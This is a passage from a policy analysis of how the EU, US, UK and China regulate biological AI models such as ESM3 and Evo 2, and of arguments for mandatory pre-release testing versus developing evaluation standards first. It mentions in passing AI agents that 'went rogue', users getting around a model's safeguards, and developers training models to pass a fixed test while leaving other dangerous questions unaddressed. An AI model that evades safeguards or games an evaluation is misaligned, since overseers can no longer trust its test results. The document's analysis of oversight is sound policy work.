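The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, offer support both for and against treating a biological model such as ESM3 as general-purpose. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But the examples in Recital 99 are models that generate text, audio, images or video.

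The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tries to make the definition easier to apply. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, which meet this test only if they count as language. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which suggests that the Commission meant human language. The guidelines also give examples of models that are out of scope despite training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, including one trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems. A protein model looks more like that example than like a chatbot.

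The compute half of the test is hard to apply because sources disagree about ESM3's training compute. *The Case for ESM3* gives 1.07×10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, which anyone can download, while Hopkins gives about the same figure for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. Hopkins is probably right. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training data. With the 771 billion tokens that the paper reports, this gives about 6.5×10²¹ FLOP for the smallest model and 4.5×10²³ for the largest. The smallest would have had to pass through the data about 165 times to reach the paper's figure. If the estimate is roughly right, the open version falls below the Commission's threshold and also fails the language test, even though its openness makes it the hardest version to control.

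Even if the Commission accepted that ESM3 is general-purpose, the model would not automatically be classed as having systemic risk, because even the larger compute figure is about a ninth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk if it judged that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for that decision and names biological sequences as an example of a type of input and output. But the Commission can apply those criteria only to a model that has already qualified as general-purpose, and ESM3 probably doesn't. If it doesn't, Article 55 does not apply, and nobody at Biohub has a duty under the Act to red-team it.

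How serious this gap is depends on how dangerous ESM3 is, and the paper's case for the danger is weaker than its legal analysis. The authors divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and haven't been checked by measurement. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The legal analysis doesn't depend on the ratings, so someone who agrees with those researchers can still accept it.

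### The counter-reading and the proposed remedies

Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the Commission could bring biological models into scope in two ways without changing the law.

One is to read "language" more widely, though a court might not accept this because it means using a useful metaphor as a definition. The guidelines don't say that the language must be human, and ESM3 processes and generates amino acid sequences much as ChatGPT does words. NVIDIA has described Evo 2 as a model of the "language of life". A footnote in the guidelines also gives this reading a little support, since it says that text includes computer code. But people read and write code, and a programmer can explain what a line of it does, while nobody can hold a conversation in protein sequences.

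Hopkins's other argument seems stronger. Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that fails the rule of thumb still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it displays significant generality and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This test depends on what the model can do, as the Act's does. The guidelines exclude the weather model only if it can perform just a narrow set of tasks, so a biological model that did many different things could be treated differently. Hopkins adds that biological models combine well because one model's output can be another's input. That makes them more useful and possibly more dangerous together, but it is weaker evidence that any one of them is general.

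Hopkins wants the Commission to settle the matter in published guidance. If it decided model by model, the results could be inconsistent, and it might never examine models that nobody brought to its attention. In the meantime, she argues, companies may reasonably conclude that the Act doesn't apply to them.

*The Case for ESM3* sets out four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- **Designate ESM3.** The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it as having systemic risk. The authors consider this the easiest short-term remedy. It would cover one family of models, and Biohub could challenge the decision.
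- **Revise the guidelines.** The Commission could drop the language requirement or add a test for generality within a field such as protein biology. It could do this alone, because the guidelines aren't binding. For the same reason, the Court of Justice could later reject the new interpretation. The authors would like this done together with designation.
- **Amend the Act.** The EU could allow the Commission to designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be the most secure legal basis, but it would mean a long legislative process.
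- **Use other EU laws.** The EU could add biological models to the list of dual-use goods whose export it controls, or include risk assessment in its proposed Biotech Act. Export controls would do little about misuse within the EU.

None of these would undo the release of a model whose weights are already public. After a designation, Biohub and the Commission would also have to work out how to test a protein model adequately, since the Code was written mainly for language models. The research exemption would remain too. Hopkins says that it covers models developed solely for scientific research, so the large commercial version of ESM3 is not exempt, but a similar model from a university group might be. The Commission has already shown some reluctance to regulate such groups. It raised its compute threshold after a public consultation because several of the smaller models in its examples came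 from academic and nonprofit developers, whom it considered unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

### US federal policy

The United States briefly had the kind of rule that the EU lacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful models. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The largest version of ESM3 exceeded this lower threshold roughly tenfold. The threshold was lower because a biological model could be worrying with far less compute than a chatbot needs. It also avoided the EU's argument over generality, because it depended on the training data.

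The order required a company to report to the government on its training runs, how it protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests based on guidance that NIST was to write. Until that guidance existed, the company had to include the results of any red-teaming it had done on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. A company that had done no such testing would have had little to report. The order set no threshold that a model had to meet, and it gave the government no general power to block a release.

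Still, a government that receives such reports learns who is building and testing these models. The reporting requirement ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes the revocation as part of a largely hands-off approach that has also included attempts to block state regulation. *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026) finds that nothing equivalent for biosecurity has replaced the order. It compares 14 US and 4 UK policy instruments with the risks of protein design tools, and finds that most of the instruments apply only after a model has produced its output. The paper came out of a short hackathon, so its list may be incomplete, but the Congressional Research Service also found no broad federal authority over AI.

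The episode also shows the weakness of making such a rule by executive order. Biden could create the duty without a vote in Congress, and his successor could remove it just as quickly. A developer planning a model that would take two years to build had no reason to expect the rule to last.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 instead sets up a voluntary process through which developers can give the government access to their models, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Government specialists may learn a lot this way, as CAISI already does through its agreements with developers, and they can test with classified knowledge that a company doesn't have. But developers can decline, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to take part. A small academic group may not think of volunteering.

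The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Nvidia helped to build the biological model Evo 2, but Arc Institute and Biohub, which release Evo 2 and ESM3, did not sign.

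Other federal rules are binding but regulate different things. The select agent regulations control who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. They would apply to a laboratory that made one of those pathogens from an AI design, but they don't require the model's developer to find out beforehand whether it could produce such a design. Congress is considering bills that would change the law for AI developers, and some that would override state law.

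### US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

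The law requires a developer to publish how it handles catastrophic risk and to follow what it published, but it doesn't require the developer to red-team its model. This is stronger than a purely voluntary promise because a company that violates its published framework can face a penalty, though a company with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments to violate.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model but gives companies less time to report. Developers must tell the state about a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adds an independent audit to the duties to publish and report. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it described, but whether she can also tell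 if the tests were any good depends on what evidence she can examine and whether she knows enough biology to judge it.

For a biological model, the thresholds matter more than these differences. California's law covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's final law uses the same two thresholds. The table compares the compute thresholds with the 1.07×10²⁴ FLOP that training the largest ESM3 model probably took.

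| Rule | Compute threshold | The largest ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, biological models (revoked) | 10²³ | About 11 times above |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³, plus language, image or video generation | Above on compute, but generates proteins |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵, if general-purpose | About a ninth of the threshold |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | About a hundredth of the threshold |

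A biological model that used a hundred times more compute might still fall outside California's law, which covers only models trained on a broad set of data and designed for general output. That wording resembles the EU's and would lead to the same argument about whether protein data is broad. The revenue threshold would also exempt most universities and nonprofits from the heaviest duties. An audit duty such as Illinois's can help with biological models only if the law covers both the model and its developer.

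The state laws can apply to biological AI models indirectly. If a large company's chatbot can operate a protein design tool for its user, the company may have to consider that ability when it assesses the chatbot's catastrophic risks. The same is true under the EU's Code. In that case the company would test the chatbot together with the tool. But someone who downloaded the tool and ran it without the chatbot would be using a model that nobody was required to test.

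### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no statute that requires AI developers to test their models for biological misuse. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with the companies, much as CAISI does in the United States. The binding rules are older and apply to people and laboratories. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop or possess biological agents as weapons, and other regulations require laboratories to assess the risks of work with genetically modified organisms. A developer who released a protein model without testing it would ordinarily have broken no AI law, even though someone who used the model to plan an attack could commit a crime.

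In 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to improve the country's defences. According to the announcement, carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from companies. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Much of the companies' contribution will therefore be access to their own products. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Basecamp Research, a British company, will give the lab access to its biological AI models.

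The lab adds capacity but creates no legal duty. Its scientists may well learn things about biological models that would help someone write a good test, but the announcement gives the lab no power to inspect a developer's model or delay its release. The lab will also depend on AI companies for much of its equipment, which would make it an awkward choice as their regulator. Its researchers will have trusted access to some of the most capable models, and GovAI found that companies evaluate models less consistently for this kind of access than for ordinary public release.

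China has more binding AI regulation than the UK, but most of it concerns services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate content such as text, images, audio or video for people in China. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop these systems without offering them to the public. They would therefore not cover a laboratory that used a protein model only for its own research. It is unclear whether they would cover a public protein design service, because a protein sequence may not count as the kind of content they describe.

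China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research into risk levels and requires institutions to get approval for, or register, work at the higher levels. These rules could cover experiments on a dangerous design, whether a person or an AI model produced it, but the law does not set out a test for the model. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards has published an AI Safety Governance Framework that lists help with biological weapons among the risks of AI, but the framework is guidance and is not legally binding.

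## The case for a legal requirement

In *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science* in August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues asked governments to require evaluation of the most advanced biological AI models before release. Many developers had already signed a voluntary statement, Responsible AI x Biodesign, promising to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and run them before releasing a model. The article calls such promises "meaningful and important" but says they "cannot stand alone". Three of its authors had helped write the paper on the genome model Evo, so the request came partly from people who work on these models.

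### Which models, which tests and who decides

The proposed law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on very large amounts of biological sequence or structure data. It would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread. The compute threshold is the same as California's and far above what even the largest ESM3 model probably needed, so at first most of the models covered would probably be those that meet the data criterion. Regulators could adjust the definition within limits, for instance to add AI systems that run laboratory experiments on their own.

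Evaluators would test whether a model could plausibly help make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity and medical treatment. To avoid creating a dangerous pathogen, they could use harmless substitutes. For example, they might test whether an AI-controlled robotic laboratory can make a benign pathogen from scratch, and score it by the percentage of steps it fully automates. Officials would set the threshold for concern in advance, whereas the EU's Code of Practice has each company define its own risk tiers.

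Congress would authorize a federal agency to put a covered model through an independent evaluation before release. The agency would design the tests with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The requirement would apply to companies and universities, whether or not they had federal funding.

A bad result would not automatically block release. Officials would decide, "with a presumption toward openness", whether to limit who can use the model or to require the developer to keep the weights private and offer access only through a hosted interface. If the evidence was unclear, this presumption would seem to favour release, and the public would bear the risk from measurement uncertainty.

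Bloomfield and colleagues didn't expect such tests to find substantial risks in the models of 2024. They wanted a law anyway because scientists could already produce high-quality data on what makes pathogens dangerous, and would probably soon produce more of it at lower cost. A developer could then train a model on that data before any agency existed to evaluate the model.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of the authors work, made a narrower request in April 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* calls the present risks low and suggests that Congress develop evaluation standards, extend the oversight of dual-use research to computer-only and private work, and set up a process to decide which sensitive datasets need managed access. These suggestions do not include compulsory testing before release, although wider dual-use oversight could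 lead to a risk review for some of the same models.

### The argument, premise by premise

When a company offers a protein model to a drug developer, both gain. If someone else uses the model to start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had no part in that exchange. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a 2026 report from a research centre at Harvard, argues that AI companies answer to their shareholders, so the harm to society from a premature release is "not fully reflected in their decision-making".

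Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a small chance of enabling an epidemic that would cost the world $1 trillion, and that its developer could pay at most $500 million before going bankrupt. A test and the safeguards it led to would cost $2 million and halve the chance of the epidemic. The developer would save money by testing only if the original chance was above 1 in 125, but the public would gain if it was above 1 in 250,000. Between those two figures, a developer that considered only its own finances would skip a test that is worth its cost to society.

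Nobody has measured the chance for any model. If it is below 1 in 250,000, the test in this example isn't worth its cost even to the public. Developers also care about more than money. Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data, though no law required it to. But a voluntary system depends on every developer of a dangerous model being that careful.

Competition makes developers less likely to test voluntarily. A careless rival can release its model while a careful developer is still paying for tests and waiting for the results. The Belfer Center argues that companies therefore tend to adopt only the limits that suit their commercial interests, and notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its limits if a competitor releases a model without equivalent protections. Academic groups also compete, mostly for publications. Bloomfield and colleagues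 list the pressure to publish quickly and developers' lack of biosecurity expertise among the reasons voluntary assessment will not be enough.

A law removes this disadvantage only among the developers it covers. Bloomfield and colleagues checked author affiliations for 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had a US-based author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most compute. A US law passed in 2024 could therefore have covered most of the leading developers, but the count is now more than two years old.

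The main argument for testing models before release, rather than penalising harm afterwards, is that nobody can recall open weights. Developers' precautions also may not last after release. Within weeks of Evo's publication, other scientists had modified it in an area its developers had tried to exclude, though their project was harmless.

Voluntary testing also lets the developer choose what to test. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published in August 2026, observes that companies often define the scope of outside testing themselves and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. A developer could truthfully announce that independent experts had examined its model, even if the experts had tested only the version with the most safeguards. A law can give that choice to someone else, but it has to do so explicitly. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for example, is binding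 but still leaves companies a lot of discretion over their tests.

Most of these premises are empirical. It is easy to confirm that nobody can recall published weights and that developers often choose their own tests. It is harder to show how much testing competition prevents, because outsiders rarely learn about tests that a company decided not to run. The argument also depends on the tests being able to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, a premise its supporters don't always state. If the tests can't do this, a mandate would add costs and might give false reassurance.

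Other parts of the argument depend on values. People can agree on the chance of an epidemic and still disagree about how much medical research they would delay to reduce it. The invented example treats a tiny chance of a trillion-dollar disaster like any other expected loss, but many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. Some may also believe that people who never consented to a risk deserve protection from it, even if the model's expected benefits are larger. Someone who believes that scientists should be free to publish until there is proof of danger could accept every factual premise and still oppose the law.

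### SecureBio's and the Belfer Center's versions

SecureBio's proposal draws on a recent case from cybersecurity. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was very good at finding weaknesses in software, so Anthropic first gave it to selected companies and government agencies, which gave them time to repair their systems. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's choice. Two months later, Anthropic released a model called Fable to the public, and officials worried that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions.

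SecureBio thinks improvising like this would be more dangerous in biology. A model can attack a computer system directly, but a person who wants to cause biological harm still has to get materials and do laboratory work. Officials would therefore have trouble telling when a model's help had become dangerous, and they would have to decide under pressure.

SecureBio's proposal is weaker than a general mandate because it would require independent biological evaluations only for models that the federal government buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models for testing and dealt with the risks found would also get some protection from lawsuits. A company that didn't sell to the government could skip the tests if it gave up that protection. This could work well for large companies with government customers and a lot to lose in court, but an academic group with a free protein model would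 have much less reason to take part. SecureBio also develops biological evaluations, so it would probably get more work if the proposal became law, though that doesn't make its account of the problem wrong.

A Belfer Center report recommends legally requiring developers of frontier models to pay for audits and red-teaming by private firms that the government licenses. The government would set the target level of safety, and the firms could set detailed requirements and fine developers. The idea comes from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The report recommends this over a government regulator because Congress moves slowly and because the people who could do the testing often earn far more in industry than in government.

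The report's argument about incentives would apply to any developer, but its scheme is for frontier models. Many of the safeguards it lists, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, suit chatbots. The report describes the open release of Evo 2 as a risk, but recommends that the government monitor such tools and does not propose an audit before release.

### What OpenAI asked for

In 2025 OpenAI still favoured voluntary testing. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company suggested letting AI developers volunteer models for federal review in return for protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. On 9 September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs urged Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common requirements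 for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents, better national preparedness, and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development. *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (Diario TI, 2026) notes that he did not name a federal bill.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. The evaluation would cover both the models' capabilities and their safeguards. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

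This would require companies to undergo a test but not to pass it. Khan (2026), in a commentary that shares the plan's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up. If the agency were short of staff, a company could sometimes wait for the deadline to pass.

OpenAI stood to gain from such a law. The June plan would override state laws on the same risks, so the company would face a single set of rules. It already tests its models for biological misuse and works with CAISI, so the new duty might cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. The request also came at a useful time. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that some of its AI agents had recently gone rogue. Lehane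 himself argues that people will not adopt AI systems they don't trust.

None of this shows that the proposed rules are bad, but a company's support for rules that suit it is weak evidence that they are strict enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June 2026, accepts more government power over the company's own business. It would let the government block or deter a dangerous release and tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue.

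Neither company's plan would do much about biological AI models. OpenAI's plan addresses advanced general-purpose systems, and Lehane would exempt researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier" and does not want safety rules to become restrictions on open weights. Anthropic's plan would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The largest ESM3 model used far less compute than that, and a nonprofit such as Arc Institute would probably not meet the financial threshold. The companies support mandatory testing of what chatbots can do in biology, which is a different duty from the one Bloomfield and colleagues proposed.

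### Would large companies capture the rules?

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House argue AI companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. When Anthropic published its plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted the same accusation. A fixed cost does burden a small company more. A $2 million evaluation would take a fifth of a $10 million budget but would hardly matter to a company that spends billions.

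Supporters of a mandate reply that it should cover only the largest developers or the most dangerous models, which would deal with most of the cost problem. Khan objects that the tests would still be a "tollbooth" for a startup once it becomes large enough to be covered. That is true, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested, if the threshold is high and the review is quick.

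It is harder to stop large companies from influencing what the tests measure. Regulators need the expertise of people who work for those companies, and an evaluator who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. The Belfer Center compares this danger to that posed by credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It suggests that developers should fund the system without choosing or directly paying their evaluators. It also suggests paying evaluators well and limiting their freedom to later join the companies they audited. Khan adds that, with only about five frontier developers, the government itself might do the assessments faster and more independently.

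These measures would help with conflicts of interest, but they wouldn't produce more experts. Biology may have an advantage here, because many people who understand dangerous pathogens work outside the AI industry. Bloomfield and colleagues note that experts who have spent years judging proposals for risky pathogen research could use that experience to assess models. These experts would still need colleagues who understand the models, but the regulator would not have to get all its expertise from the companies it regulates.

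### The cost to academic laboratories

A compulsory evaluation could delay an academic group's paper, and a bad result could prevent open release altogether. Bloomfield and colleagues write that trying to control a very wide range of AI research would probably do more harm than good, so they limit the duty to very large models and those trained on especially sensitive data. They also want automated tests where possible and enough public funding for a quick review.

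Supporters of a legal requirement compare it to rules scientists already accept, such as those for experiments on people and for handling live Ebola virus. These rules show that compulsory review can coexist with productive research. But a review committee can identify most of the risks to participants by reading the plan for an experiment, while an evaluator of a biological model has to predict what unknown users might do with it later. Oversight of dual-use research is a closer precedent because it also deals with possible misuse, and it covers only a tiny fraction of biology.

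The reply succeeds for most laboratories, since a group that trained a modest protein model on public data would have no new duty. The burden would fall on the few groups with sensitive data about dangerous viruses, where the case for a check is strongest. Its size would depend on the agency. If a group waited six months for an evaluator, a team in a country without such a rule could publish first. The article doesn't estimate how long a review would take or what it would cost. A legal deadline like the one in OpenAI's plan would protect the laboratory from a slow agency. But if the laboratory could publish the weights as soon as the deadline passed, a shortage of evaluators would lead to the release of an untested model that could not be withdrawn.

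## The case for standards and measurement first

A compulsory test does little good if nobody can run it reliably. People who want standards first can agree that some biological AI models may be dangerous and that Congress may eventually have to act. They object to requiring a test now because legislators would have to choose one before scientists know which tests predict real harm.

NIST's draft guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), supports the argument that the science of evaluation is still immature. NIST describes its own recommended approaches as "still nascent" and writes that best practices for evaluating capabilities and measuring misuse risk "remain in flux". A model's score on one task may not predict its performance on a related one, and a low-cost test may suggest a danger that a more realistic test doesn't confirm.

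### What could go wrong with an early law

Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2024 that restricted any model able to beat expert virologists on a written test. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the think tank CSIS, says researchers found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. As other models caught up, the regulator would have had to restrict them all, whether or not they could help anyone through a real attack, or ignore the limit until Congress changed it. NIST's draft warns that tests simpler than the misuse itself often reveal little, because leading models already match human experts on them.

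Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. CSIS describes a trial in which Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people plan and acquire a biological weapon. The company had decided that a score of 80% would indicate a substantial increase in risk. The average participant scored below that, but one employee scored 91%. If a law had set the limit at 80% without specifying whose score counted, Anthropic could have argued that the model passed and a regulator that it failed. NIST recommends looking closely at high scorers, since they may represent a serious risk even when the average gain is small.

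The systems that need testing are also changing, because language models can now operate biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that in recent evaluations AI agents could already do some of the work of choosing and running several of these tools. A law that required each developer to test its own model in isolation would miss what a language model and a biological tool can do together.

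If the law sets a fixed test, a developer could also train its model to refuse the kinds of question on the test and do nothing about other dangerous questions. Its lawyers might advise against further testing, because a bad result would be evidence against the company in a later lawsuit. Officials and the public might take a pass as proof that the model is safe. This false assurance would be especially harmful if it persuaded a hesitant developer to publish a model's weights.

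A standards body can correct its mistakes sooner than a legislature can. NIST published its first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and a much longer second draft the following January. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. Congress rarely revises a statute in six months. Developers may also be more willing to share failed tests with a body that can't fine them. The body needs those results because developers know their models best, though government agencies know more about who might attack and how.

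The argument about freezing a bad test is strongest against a statute that specifies the test. It is weaker against the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, which leaves the design to an agency that could update it. But the agency still needs a test that works. Without one, it must either accept weak evidence of safety or restrict models on weak evidence of danger, and developers could challenge those restrictions in court.

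### NIST's work on biological models

In October 2024, NIST issued a public request for information on specialised models, called *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*. It covered protein design tools, genome assembly tools, platforms that run experiments automatically and foundation models trained on chemical or biological data, among others, as quoted in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024). NIST asked for suggestions for benchmarks, evaluation tools and ways to reduce risks, according to FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models*. Comments closed on 3 December 2024.

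NIST was already working on AI 800-1 by then, and the document could have become the first federal guide to red-teaming a protein or genome model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commented on the first draft in *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, asking NIST to cover the largest biological models explicitly and give them their own section. The centre argued that ESM3 met the definition of a dual-use foundation model in President Biden's executive order, partly because it could do many different tasks within biology.

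The centre also proposed guidance on red-teaming these models. Developers would protect the exercise with stronger cybersecurity and decide in advance which details to keep secret. They would use harmless substitutes where possible, and any laboratory partners would follow the federal policy on dual-use research. Developers would also consider what happens when someone combines the new model with other tools, because a second model could refine a design of little concern into a dangerous one.

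NIST's second draft added a long appendix on chemical and biological risk, but the appendix focuses on models that act as assistants, especially for laboratory work. It calls protein design models and similar systems "important potential sources of risk" but does not cover them, because evaluating them typically involves "other measurement approaches".

Some of the appendix could still help people who test biological models. It ranks substitute tasks by how informative they are. The most direct evidence comes from a task that closely matches the feared misuse, or from a safe task with the same technical demands, such as making a benign virus. If neither is practical, testers can examine one critical step or a task that takes similar skill. NIST asks them to record why they think the substitute predicts performance on the real task, and to use several substitutes where they can.

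The appendix also suggests comparing a new model with a better-understood one. Suppose laboratory studies had shown that an older chatbot gave dangerous help. If a new chatbot scored much lower on related questions, its developer might reasonably judge the risk manageable without repeating the laboratory work. The method would suit small research groups because it costs little. But it needs a well-studied model for comparison, and in 2024 the Johns Hopkins centre knew of no public study of misuse risk from any biological AI model.

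AI 800-1, which would be voluntary even if finalized, has stalled as a draft. NIST released the second version on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines, and comments closed on 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the project, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, listed no further step as of December 2025. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that the draft had still been an active project in August 2025.

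### The AI Action Plan and CAISI's tests

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes measurement a federal job but doesn't require developers to take part. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, CAISI is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones, in partnership with their developers. It is also to build evaluations with national security agencies and research institutions, and keep them up to date. NIST and other science agencies are to support research on how to measure AI systems, and CAISI is to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can compare methods.

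Under its voluntary agreements with developers, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also contracted SecureBio to develop biological evaluations, before SecureBio won similar work from the European Commission. This arrangement suits the standards-first approach because CAISI can try a test on a real model and replace it if it doesn't work, without putting anyone in breach of the law.

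Most frontier models are language models, so the plan's wording doesn't guarantee that CAISI will test a protein or genome model. Hopkins wants CAISI to choose a very small number of biological models and offer their developers an evaluation. In choosing them, she would consider a model's training data, generality, compute and ability to work with other models. Evo 2, the largest biological model when she wrote, used about 2.25×10²⁴ FLOP, far below the thresholds in the California and New York laws. But she argues that biological training data may give such a model more worrying abilities than a larger chatbot has.

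She also wants CAISI to concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. The center would decide which outcomes matter most, identify the capabilities that could produce them, and only then design tests. Dozens of tests for every kind of biological harm would cost too much and divert attention to lesser dangers. If CAISI did this well, a later law could require a short list of tests that had already worked.

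It would need money and staff to do so, and waiting for better measurement makes sense only if that work is funded. CSIS also recommends that CAISI test the most advanced biological tools, including noncommercial ones, but warns that the administration proposed cutting the budgets of NIST and CAISI even though its own plan depends on them.

### What GovAI would measure

Researchers outside government have made more progress on how to report results. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consultation with 23 experts, some from AI companies and governments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then compared the standard with three of the most detailed safety reports of spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report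 gave useful details that the other two left out. The companies could evidently have disclosed more, and a common format would have made the gaps obvious.

STREAM deals with what a model can do, whereas GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, deals with the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. It starts from the premise that there is no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards work or to compare them between companies.

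Under its proposal, companies would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results separately for each category of biological risk. They would also report how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous. Model A blocks 98% of the dangerous questions and 30% of the harmless ones, while Model B blocks 95% and 2%. Model A blocks three more dangerous questions than Model B, but also about 280,000 more harmless ones. If companies reported only the percentage of dangerous questions blocked, Model A would look better, and a model that blocked every biology question would get a perfect score.

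Companies would also report how easily someone could bypass the safeguards and how the model performed afterward. The same bypass could be serious in a model with a lot of dangerous knowledge but may not matter much in one with little.

GovAI wants a separate assessment for each major way a company offers its model, including trusted access for vetted scientists. Those scientists could get fewer restrictions in return for closer supervision by the company. The company would also have to strengthen its safeguards as the model gave people more biological help, even before the model crossed the company's next formal threshold. It would report how it reassessed those safeguards after new findings.

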